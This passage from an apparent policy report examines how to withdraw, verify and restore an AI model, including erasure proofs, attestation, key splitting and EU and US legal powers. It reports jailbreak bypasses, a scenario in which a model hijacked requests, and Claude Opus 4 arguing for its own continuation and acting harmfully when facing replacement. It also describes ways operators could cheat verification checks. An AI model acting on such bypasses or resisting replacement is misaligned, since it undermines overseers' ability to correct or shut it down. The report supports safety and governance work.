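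Lost speed is no longer much of an obstacle to using the protection. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of about 1–3% when running models on a server with eight GPUs, although badly configured software lost 30–40%. They didn't test whether the protection resists attack.

Physical attacks by the machine's owner are the bigger worry, because in a withdrawal the owner is the one under suspicion. An owner who extracts the signing key from a chip can sign reports for software that isn't running, and attacks of this kind already work on current processors. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that the GPU's report depends on a trustworthy main processor, and that research so far deals mainly with keeping data secret, not with showing where something came from or how recent it is. Attestation also covers only the machines that provide it. If a host sends reports for 400 of its 500 servers,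 Arden still doesn't know what the other 100 are running.

### Destroying the key

Deleting a file from a modern solid-state drive may leave its contents behind, since the drive moves data internally and can keep old versions. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) concludes that the most reliable check is to read every physical block of memory, but that nobody would do this in practice because it takes so much time and money.

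A host can avoid the problem by storing Wren only in encrypted form. To withdraw the model, it destroys the key, which may be just 32 bytes long. Every file encrypted with that key then becomes useless, including forgotten backups. The host must also restart any machine that has Wren loaded, since that machine can keep running the model without the key. It can then give Arden the deletion record from the device that held the key, along with evidence of the restarts.

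The record shows that one copy of the key is gone, but someone may already have written the key down or saved the weights unencrypted. It is much easier to believe that nobody did if the key was created inside a device that never releases it, and Arden should insist on such a device before handing over the weights. The technology for putting such storage on AI chips is less mature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for more research into memory that keeps keys and licences safe from tampering. An operator who could restore a chip's memory to its state of the day before would recover the destroyed key.

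### Proving that a memory is empty

An inspector can show that a device no longer contains Wren by filling its memory with other data. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) call this a proof of secure erasure in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*.

Suppose a device has exactly 100 GB of memory of all kinds, and Wren takes up 60 GB. The inspector sends 100 GB of random numbers, which can't be compressed, and then reads them all back. If all the numbers are correct, they fill the whole memory and leave no room for Wren.

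The inspector can save time by checking randomly chosen positions. An operator that secretly kept Wren had room for only 40 GB of the numbers, so it can answer correctly only 40% of the time. Its chance of passing 20 checks is 0.4^20, or about one in 90 million. Smaller hidden files take more checks to detect. The inspector needs about 460 to catch a 1 GB file with 99% probability.

The proof fails if the inspector is wrong about the size of the memory. If the device really has 160 GB, it can store all the random numbers and still keep Wren. The proof also doesn't prevent further use if the owner copied Wren elsewhere beforehand, since the owner can erase it from the device, pass the test, and load it again a minute later.

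The device could also cheat by getting help from another machine during the test. Earlier methods assumed that inspectors had cut it off from the network. Bursuc and colleagues showed that the device can stay connected if the connection is relatively slow, because the inspector can set a time limit too short for outside help. The margin is tiny inside a data centre, where fetching data from another server takes about one or two millionths of a second, roughly ten times as long as reading local memory, according to Cankaya. Cankaya knows of no one who has yet told the two apart over a data-centre network.

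*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports the first practical comparison of these protocols on small connected devices. The protocols worked, though slow devices needed several seconds, and no protocol was best in every setting.

*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes experiments by the engineering firm Amodo Design on filling the memory of AI servers with random numbers. Sending enough numbers to fill a whole rack, about 500 TB, would take two to three hours over a normal data-centre link, so the firm has each machine generate them from a short seed. A machine could then cheat by deleting the numbers and recalculating them when asked. To prevent this, Amodo makes each number depend on a long chain of earlier ones. The processor it tested could do 40,900 steps of the calculation within the time limit of one thousandth of a second,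 so the firm designed the chain to require at least 65,536 steps.

The extra calculation is slow. Filling 130 GiB as a single chain would take about 61 hours. With the memory split into many shorter chains, Amodo estimates that filling all the working memory in one unit of a leading NVIDIA system (a GB200 tray) would take 43 minutes. Filling the disks as well would take about 24 hours, because they slow down sharply during long writes.

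Amodo has run the full procedure only on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, where it wiped more than 1,900 MB of 2 GB of memory and all of an attached drive. The wiping program itself always takes up some memory. Amodo expects to keep this below 1 GiB on large servers, which is far too little to hold a leading model but enough for a compressed one with a billion parameters.

A wipe also erases everything else on the machine, so no hospital would wipe its main servers to remove one program. Wiping makes more sense when a host is about to return rented servers or give them to another customer.

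### What exists today

Most work on stronger checks is aimed at treaties on AI development, and much of it is in the pilot stage. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on July 28, 2026 to support such tools. Amodo was then building a pilot that combines network recording with DiFR on a rack of NVIDIA H200s.

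Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project closer to Arden's needs. The startup is fitting two eight-GPU servers with equipment to check where they are, how they are used and which model they have loaded. A government-funded institute will attack the system without showing Lucid its test plan in advance, and the partners will publish the results even if the system fails. Lucid says that the system won't be good enough for a treaty, that nobody has worked out how to scale it up, and that it can't detect undeclared machines.

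| Method | Built or tested | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the service | Audits of 31 services by Gao and colleagues and 26 by *API-TAIL* | Reliable detection when a close relative handles a few requests |
| Repeating the calculation | Amodo's pilot, under construction in July 2026 | Independent attacks on the whole system |
| Mathematical proof | *Sable*, on one GPU | Routine use on live traffic |
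| Attestation | Available on current servers at little cost | Coverage of a whole data centre; protection against an owner with physical access |
| Proof of erasure | Small devices; speed tests on AI hardware | A complete wipe of a large AI server, disks included |

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* calls existing attestation tools a patchwork and proposes extending them to a whole data centre, with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could access. For a near-term withdrawal, Arden should plan to rely on declarations, logs and test questions, and add attestation where its hosts already support it.

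### A ladder of evidence

After a suspension, an operator or host could provide evidence in this order, going further when the danger is greater or when it has held the weights:

1. **Within a day, a signed declaration.** It lists every product, key and backup route that used Wren, when each stopped, and what replaced it. Arden should chase anyone who doesn't reply, as companies do in product recalls.
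2. **Within three days, matching records.** The operator provides its usage log and the change that removed Wren from its software, and the supplier provides its billing record. Both preserve the originals.
3. **For at least a month, unannounced questions.** An outside tester compares the service with its declared fallback on changing dates, and repeats any failed test before accusing anyone.
4. **For anyone who held the weights, an independent audit.** The auditor chooses servers at random, checks the list against purchase records, and interviews staff in private.
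5. **Where the hardware allows it, attestation from every server that could run Wren.** The host explains each server that doesn't report and each hash that isn't on the approved list.
6. **For copies that the host no longer needs, proof of destruction.** The host provides the key-deletion record and evidence of restarts, or a proof of erasure for machines that leave its control.

Calder could stop after the matching records, because it never had the weights and its supplier can confirm that the requests ended. The cloud host should continue to the audit and, if its servers support it, attestation. A bank that had licensed Wren to run on its own computers should continue to proof of destruction if the withdrawal becomes permanent, and one of its directors should sign a statement that the bank kept no other copy.

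## What makes a withdrawal reversible?

A bank that has destroyed its copy of Wren can't switch the model back on if the alarm turns out to be false. A developer that has merely stopped answering requests might restore the service within an hour, but only if it has kept several things besides the weights.

### What Arden has to keep

If Arden lost Wren's weights, it could only train again, which would give operators a new model under the old name.

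Arden also needs the settings it ran Wren with, including the system prompt (standing instructions the developer adds to every conversation). It needs the safety filters too, which often have their own weights. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, an engineer who restarted Fable 5 with the wrong safeguards could have made something close to Mythos 5 available to all customers.

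If Arden repairs Wren by changing its weights, customers' fine-tuned versions may stop working properly, because the fine-tuning adjustments were made for one exact version of the model. Customers would then have to fine-tune again. A filter added outside the model leaves the adjustments usable, which is a good reason to try a filter first.

Logs can expire during a long suspension. Anthropic could keep Fable 5 customers' prompts from Bedrock for up to 30 days, so a prompt from launch day, June 9, would have reached the limit on July 9, eight days after the model came back. Arden should therefore pause automatic deletion as soon as it withdraws Wren.

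Finally, Arden needs each customer's configuration, such as usage limits, permissions and regions. When Amazon restored Fable 5, Bedrock no longer listed the model in Stockholm, so a customer whose software requested it there would have had to change that software. Arden should save a dated copy of all these settings before the shutdown, and practise restoring Wren from that copy on a private system.

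### Four degrees of withdrawal

| Step | What is left | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Disable access | Weights on the servers, ready to run | Accept requests again, probably within minutes |
| Quarantine the weights | Encrypted weights in offline storage | Unlock and reload them, probably within hours or days |
| Destroy the key | Encrypted files that nobody can read | Find another copy of the key or the weights |
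| Delete the weights | Nothing, if there are no other copies | Train a new model |

Quarantine means taking Wren off the servers and locking it away so no one can restart it by accident or as a favour to one customer. Quarantine takes longer to reverse than a simple block, but it protects better against theft.

Destroying a key is final only if nobody has another copy of the key or the model. Arden can send the cloud host the model again if the host destroys its key, but if Arden destroys the only key to the only copy, it has in effect deleted Wren.

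Arden could also split the key among several people. Suppose it wants any two holders to be able to unlock Wren together. It draws a straight line on a graph, crossing the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and gives each holder one point on the line. Two points are enough to draw the line and read off the key. One point reveals nothing, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. (Real systems do this with whole numbers and remainders, and use curves to require more holders.)

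Arden could split the key that unlocks Wren into five shares, any three of which would be enough to use it. If Arden kept two shares and gave one each to a regulator, an auditor and a host, it couldn't restart Wren alone. If each share independently has a 5% chance of being lost, the chance of losing the key is about 0.1%, compared with 5% if a single holder has the whole key.

### Going back to the previous version

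The quickest repair is to restore whatever was running before the fault appeared. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reversed a model update. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began returning to the previous version, a process they spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

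OpenAI could act before it understood the fault because it still had a version that had worked the week before. It later said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had probably combined to weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. One of the changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The update had passed its tests before launch, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. A developer that reruns only its old tests on a repaired model could release the same flaw again. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to block future launches over such problems.

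This case was easy because the update was only days old and OpenAI was restoring its own product, with no resellers to coordinate. An earlier version may have the same fault. In the hijacked-requests scenario that O'Brien and colleagues describe, the company refuses to restore any earlier model until it has tested whether that model could do the same thing.

### Repairing a model and bringing it back

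If a tester finds a phrasing that makes Wren explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and every earlier version gives the same answer, Arden has to repair the model.

Engineers start by running the tester's exact prompts on a quarantined copy, with the original settings and filters, to find out whether the fault is in the weights, a filter or the surrounding software. A wrong diagnosis could leave the restored service just as dangerous. In the hijacked-requests scenario, the security team finds out only after the shutdown that the model itself caused the hijacking. If the team had only looked for an intruder and then restarted the model, the hijacking could have resumed.

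Next, Arden chooses between retraining the model and adding a filter. Retraining takes longer and can introduce new faults. A filter is quicker, but the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, so anyone who gets past the filter can still reach it.

Arden then tests the repair against the original finding and against reworded prompts that the repair's engineers have never seen. Arden should also measure how the repair affects ordinary users. If a new filter stops 99.5% of the dangerous prompts but wrongly blocks 2% of the 5,000 notes that the hospital company Calder checks each day, the pharmacists lose 100 checks a day.

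Somebody who gains nothing from Wren's return should repeat the tests and be free to publish the results. The person who reported the fault should also test the model again, since they know which variations they didn't try. Anthropic, for example, reviewed the June report with Amazon.

Arden can then return Wren to a few users at a time. If the repaired model still gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 conversations, Arden needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one. A service with 2 million conversations a day could reach that number in a day and a half by restoring access to 1% of its users.

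Restoring access in stages is much less useful against deliberate misuse, because the first customers back are usually the most trusted. Mythos 5 returned to approved organisations five days before Fable 5 returned to the public. That probably limited the risk, but it was a poor test of whether Fable 5's new classifier would withstand hostile users.

After Wren returns to service, Arden has to watch for the fault and decide in advance what would make it suspend Wren again. Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to monitor reports around the clock.

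### How Fable 5 changed after its return

In July, users complained that Fable 5 blocked basic biology questions, but this was not a change. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries since launch. Many users had probably not run into the block during the model's three days on sale in June. An August update reduced these blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing.

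The model returned with tighter limits on coding, which Anthropic loosened a few months later in the next version, Fable 5.1. *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of Anthropic's coding tool should expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Fable 5.1 is also allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write code that exploits them.

The Amazon researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. This means that within months Anthropic was openly selling much of the behaviour that had led to the June order. That fits the company's argument that the bypass was minor, and it suggests that a short suspension would have been enough. It doesn't show that officials were wrong to act in June, when they had less evidence and less time.

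Access to the less restricted model has recovered more slowly. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it could offer the model only to a set of US organisations and was still working with the government to include foreign partners.

### Who should decide that a model is safe to return?

One worried engineer may be enough to stop a model, but restarting it should take more people. A mistaken restart could repeat the incident when users think the problem is fixed, which is worse than losing days of service to a mistaken shutdown.

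O'Brien and colleagues point to vaccine trials as a precedent. When a participant falls ill, the company or an independent safety board can pause the trial. The board investigates and recommends restarting the trial, keeping it stopped, or restarting slowly with more testing. Regulators then accept the advice or ask for more information. The process can be slow. AstraZeneca, for example, needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its COVID-19 trials.

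For Arden, a similar panel might include its head of safety, an outside tester and someone from a safety-critical operator such as Calder. The sales director could give evidence about the cost of staying offline but should not have a vote. The panel should set a date for its next review, so that a suspension doesn't continue only because nobody has asked to end it.

O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for returning a model to service once it has shown it can cause a catastrophe. If no fix is good enough, they think the developer should decommission it. Most cases will be less clear, and the panel will need a way to rank them.

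Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could discover it. The Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work in Anthropic's own tests.

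These are sensible questions, but the companies writing them sell the models that would be judged on the scale. The answers can also change during a suspension. Attackers who hear about a bypass know there is something to find, so the bypass may become easier to discover while the model is offline. The draft scale also leaves out the harm done by the withdrawal. A panel deciding on Wren would need to know what Calder's pharmacists are using in the meantime, and how many dangerous drug combinations they are missing.

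### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to permanently delete models. These cases concern how the companies obtained their training data, not what the models might do next.

Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The FTC commissioners approved the settlement and made no further changes to the order, according to an FTC letter to a public commenter. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had deleted the models, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

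An order can affect more than the company that signs it. The FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete its facial-recognition images and the algorithms built from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

Deletion orders don't need to be fast, because they mainly stop a company from profiting from data it should not have used. But ninety days would be far too long for a model that was helping someone grow a virus. For a danger that urgent, a regulator could order quarantine at once and decide about deletion later.

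The FTC may be moving away from ordering deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people see such orders as "the more extreme measures". The agency's settlement that month with the dating site OkCupid, which had supplied photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014, did not require deletion. Clarifai still deleted 3 million photos and the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models there had been or how long it had used them.

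Regulators can also change their minds about a final order. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* describes how the FTC set aside its completed settlement with Rytr, whose product generates marketing text. A similar reversal could not bring back the models Everalbum deleted. If a company disputes a deletion order, it would be safer to keep the model in quarantine until the appeals are over.

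### Keeping the evidence

Besides serving as evidence, a copy of the dangerous model can help with the repair. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to break through a developer's filters, and the developer uses its own copy of that model to train better defences.

Keeping the copy creates a risk that somebody will steal it. Even a 1% annual risk adds up to nearly 10% over a decade. Deleting Arden's copy makes most sense when it is the last one and the investigation is over. If thousands of people have already downloaded Wren, deleting Arden's copy would destroy evidence and barely reduce the danger.

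The Everalbum order has a useful rule for this conflict. The company could keep material that a government agency requested or the law required, including evidence for a lawsuit, but it had to tell the FTC exactly what it was keeping and why. Once the reason no longer applied, it had 30 days to delete the material. Arden could adopt the same rule for Wren and split the key among several holders until the material is deleted.

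In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called Anthropic's commitments "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs".

Anthropic wants to help researchers and users who value old models, but it also gives a safety reason. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence when faced with replacement, and behaved harmfully when it had no other option. Anthropic thinks models may resist retirement less if the circumstances of retirement worry them less. Less resistance would help in an emergency withdrawal, but the announcement includes no test of whether the promise reduces it.

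The promise contains no exception for a model that proves too dangerous to keep, and it doesn't cover what happens to the weights if Anthropic closes. It also commits Anthropic only to storing models, not to running them. Storage is cheap, but the cost of keeping models in service rises roughly in proportion to their number. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Claude Opus 3 stayed available to paying users after its formal retirement in January 2026, but the company has not committed to doing this for every model.

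### Certificates and software packages

Other parts of computing separate a pause from a permanent ban. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a small file signed by a trusted authority. The standard for these certificates lets the authority revoke one permanently or put it on hold. A hold suits the certificate on an employee's lost smart card, since the card may be found the next day.

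When the authority lifts a hold, it removes the certificate from its current list of revoked certificates, so someone who later checks an old signature against that list can't tell whether the certificate was on hold when its owner signed. The industry's rules for public websites forbid holds, so they are now used mainly inside companies and governments.

Arden could publish a signed list that marks each version of Wren as active, on hold or revoked, and keep every past entry. Operators' software would check the list. If a version were on hold, the software would switch to the fallback and save the configuration, and if it were revoked, the software would delete any copy.

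Programmers have a gentler option for faulty software packages, the ready-made code they build into their own products. On the main package sites for Python and Rust, a package's owner can "yank" a version. New projects then normally avoid that version, but a project that already specifies it exactly can still download it. The owner can undo the yank at any time.

This caution exists because deletion breaks other people's products. In 2016 a programmer removed left-pad, an 11-line package, from the main site for JavaScript packages, and software that depended on it stopped building around the world. The site's operators restored it about two hours later.

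Hugging Face could yank a version of Wren that makes too many arithmetic mistakes. This would steer new users away without breaking the clinic's note-taking tool, which requests that exact version. Yanking wouldn't keep the virus instructions from an attacker, who could also request the exact version.

### What operators don't get back

Restoring a model doesn't put an operator's business back where it was. Suppose Calder spends 120 hours moving its coding agent from Wren to another developer's model, and would need 80 hours to test Wren again and move back. If Wren saves ten hours a month compared with the substitute, Calder would need eight months to make up the 80 hours.

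Wren may not stay competitive that long. Fable 5.1 came out about twelve weeks after Fable 5, judging by the earliest retirement dates Anthropic lists for its models. The suspension took up more than two and a half of those weeks, and some operators may sensibly have waited for the next version.

The commercial terms can also change. When Fable 5 returned, subscribers on most paid plans could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until July 7, after which they would have to pay separately. Anthropic later moved the deadline to July 12, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The same article argues that when countries see Washington restrict access to leading models, they have a strong incentive to build their own or find less restrictive partners. A hospital outside the United States could reasonably choose a somewhat weaker model that it is less likely to lose overnight, and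 might keep it long after Fable 5 came back.

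## Which authorities can order a withdrawal, and whom does the order bind?

A hospital worried about losing its model overnight has to consider governments as well as Arden. The European Union has published rules for taking a model off the market, although most of those for high-risk products such as medical software don't apply yet. The United States used a private letter to force the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026. Both the EU rules and the US letter put most of the burden on the developer, and neither clearly binds an unrelated party who runs a fine-tuned copy.

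### Models and systems in EU law

The EU AI Act treats models and systems separately. Wren is a model. Calder's medication tool and Arden's chat assistant, which both run on Wren, are systems. Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model or system and markets it under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system in its work. Arden is therefore the provider of Wren. Calder built its medication tool for its own pharmacists, so it is both provider and deployer of that tool.

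Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a recall as any measure that aims to return a system already available to deployers to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Under these definitions, Arden would withdraw its chat assistant by turning away new customers. Cutting off existing customers would be a recall, even though none of them had ever held a copy.

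Both definitions mention only systems. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, did not change that wording in the EU AI Act. Another part of the Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to "withdraw or recall the model", but the Act does not define what that means. Withdrawal is easy to apply to a hosted model, which Arden can stop serving. Recall makes much less sense for published weights, because someone who sends a file back to Arden still has the file. A court might require only that Arden take down its download page and warn the users it knows about, but the definitions do not include such a rule.

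### What the Commission can ask of a developer

*Article 93* gives the Commission the power to ask for a withdrawal or recall. The Commission exercises this power through its AI Office, which has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026).

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores its request. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €300 million, while one with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million. The provider has a right to be heard before the Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

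The article oddly sets a vaguer test for its harshest measure, withdrawal or recall, than for safety measures. Before the Commission asks for safety measures against a "systemic risk" (roughly, widespread harm from the most capable models), it must evaluate the model and have a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal and recall requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". Arden's lawyers would presumably argue that a recall needs at least as much evidence as a request for safety measures.

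The Commission gained these enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it says it prefers technical discussions with developers and may use its formal powers when discussions are not enough. A developer can offer binding commitments during these discussions, and the Commission may then close the matter.

Discussions would be too slow if Wren were helping people grow a virus. For urgent cases, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These rules entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

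The Commission must first find that the developer appears to have broken the Act. This is a problem if a model is dangerous even though its developer followed every rule. It may matter less for the most capable models, whose developers have a legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, since the Commission could treat failure to fix the danger as a breach of that duty. But it could be an obstacle with older models, because the Commission's *General FAQ* gives developers until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

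The same regulation lets the Commission gather much better evidence than an outsider could. The Commission can demand access to the weights and to the machines that run the model, and can make the developer turn off logs that would reveal what the inspectors are testing. If the Commission moves towards a fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can see the documents they rely on, but it has no right to see the file earlier. A developer that received an urgent order might therefore know little more about the evidence than Anthropic did in June.

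An EU order can bind a developer in California, but it applies only to the EU market, so Arden could keep serving Wren everywhere else.

Article 93 also doesn't mention hosts. If Amazon serves Wren in Europe, the Commission would address its request to Arden, and Arden would have to get Amazon to act. The Act has rules for "distributors", but it defines them as companies that make a system available, and a cloud host that offers only the bare model doesn't fit that definition well.

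### Orders against products

The rules for products are stricter and reach more companies. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Article 24 requires distributors to correct, withdraw or recall such a system themselves, or make sure that the provider or another responsible company does.

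The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for safety components in products such as medical devices. Systems already in service by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If Calder's medication tool falls in the medical-device group and Calder never significantly changes its design, the AI Act's duty to recall it might never apply.

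Article 79 of the Act gives national authorities their own power to order a recall. It applies from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*. An authority that has good reason to think a system is dangerous must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the "relevant operator" to fix, withdraw or recall it by a deadline the authority sets, which can be at most 15 working days. If the operator does too little, the authority can restrict or recall the system itself.

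"Operator" here includes providers, deployers, importers and distributors. A national authority could therefore send an order to Calder, or to the firm that sells the clinic tool, without involving Arden. Until the high-risk rules start, though, a medication tool could break few rules apart from the Act's bans and transparency requirements. Once they start, an authority that receives a report of a serious incident must take appropriate measures within seven days, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*.

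The authority has to notify the Commission and the other member states of any restriction it imposes. If none of them objects within three months, the law treats the measure as justified.

The Omnibus also moved some cases away from national authorities. Under the amended Article 75, only the AI Office can act against most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The AI Office would therefore handle a case about Arden's chat assistant, and the national authority would handle one about Calder's tool. A national authority that suspected a problem with the chat assistant could ask the AI Office to look into it, and the office would have up to four months to say whether it would act. An authority investigating Calder's tool might need facts about Wren that only Arden has. The AI Office can force Arden to hand them over, and has up to 30 days to pass them on to the authority.

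These are outer limits, and officials could act within hours if they agreed on the danger. The split matters little for a hosted model, because every product built on Wren stops when Arden stops serving it. It matters most for downloaded copies, because the AI Office and perhaps 27 countries would each have to deal with different companies.

### Does an order to Arden reach Wren-Med?

The university group that made Wren-Med may have its own duties as a provider, depending on how much it changed Wren. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) takes the view that a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

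Suppose Arden trained Wren with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. The group would become a provider if it used more than 10²⁵ to modify the model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training, which here would be under 3 × 10²³, so the group is at least 33 times below the threshold. If Arden had kept its figure secret and the group couldn't estimate it, the guidelines would set the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10²⁵, and the group would still be at least 11 times below it. The hobbyist who compressed Wren-Med for laptops did little or no training and is even further below the threshold.

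The clinic software firm is the provider of its note-taking tool, but not of the model inside it. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* reaches the same conclusion about a company that lightly fine-tunes a model and sells a product under its own brand.

Arden is therefore the only model provider in the chain. The Commission might argue that Wren-Med is still legally Wren, and so is covered by a request to recall Wren. Even if a court agreed, the request would bind only Arden, which can't switch off other people's copies. If the university group had trained heavily enough to become a provider, the Commission would need to send it a separate request. This is a poor result for a recall, because the copies most likely to share Wren's fault are the lightly changed ones, whose makers are the least likely to have duties of their own.

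To stop the clinic tool, a national authority would have to find out that the software firm exists and that its tool contains Wren, and then order the firm to act.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is also a poor measure of danger, because someone can strip a model's safeguards with very little training. The Commission's guidelines leave it room to act in that case, since the one-third figure is only "indicative" and the underlying test includes systemic risk. Its *General FAQ* is stricter and says fine-tuners become providers specifically when they pass one third. Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the point. The Commission says that few modifications may meet the test today and that its approach may change.

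Arden could also not count as Wren's provider at all. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution and a company builds the model into a product for the EU anyway, that company becomes the model's provider. The Commission would then have to send its request to that company, which may know very little about how Wren works.

### The letter of June 2026

The US government had no comparable law on withdrawing AI models, so it used export controls. The Commerce Department can use an "is-informed" letter to tell a company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department regularly sends such letters to American companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, and often follows them with public restrictions.

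The department keeps the letters private, which is reasonable when a letter concerns one suspicious buyer who might find another supplier if the letter were public. Secrecy is harder to justify for a product whose customers around the world will notice within hours that it is gone.

The Commerce Department could also impose the licence requirement alone. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export-control bureau, told Congress that an is-informed letter doesn't need formal sign-off from the Departments of State, Defense or Energy, S&P Global reported. Those departments review applications for export licences, so they would normally have a say in whether Anthropic got one.

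The letter required a licence for any export of the two models, re-export from one foreign country to another, or transfer within a country. According to Mayer Brown, the department relied on two powers. One lets it temporarily control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

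Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted that these powers extended that far. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify that item.

They had a stronger objection, which was that Anthropic's customers received only answers over a network, never the weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, the department had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.

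The lawyers accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence. But the military intelligence rule applies only to particular countries, and the letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. The power over emerging technologies may be a better basis for an order that broad, though the objection about remote access would still apply. Legion LegalTech also argued in its lawsuit that the department had exceeded its authority.

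Even if the letter was lawful, export control is a poor tool for many safety problems. If Wren gave dangerous medical advice, export control wouldn't protect American patients, because Arden could lawfully keep serving them. It also can't recover weights already abroad. In June it led to a complete withdrawal only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality.

Mayer Brown suggested that the department could instead publish a control based on technical thresholds, so that every developer would know what worries the government. Members of Congress made similar complaints at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation doesn't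 necessarily mean more national security.

### A voluntary framework and a proposed court test

Kessler pointed to an executive order of June 2, 2026 as the current framework. The order tells agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. This could prevent some withdrawals if the government finds problems early. But Kessler also told Congress that companies know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part, which makes the scheme sound less voluntary.

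Another presidential document from that month could hinder a withdrawal. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a national security memorandum that tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the military used Wren, Arden might need permission to withdraw it from every operator. The government has good reason for this rule, since a sudden shutdown could endanger soldiers during an operation, but the rule could also keep a faulty model running where its mistakes are most dangerous.

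Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts. By October it was circulating a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on October 16. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

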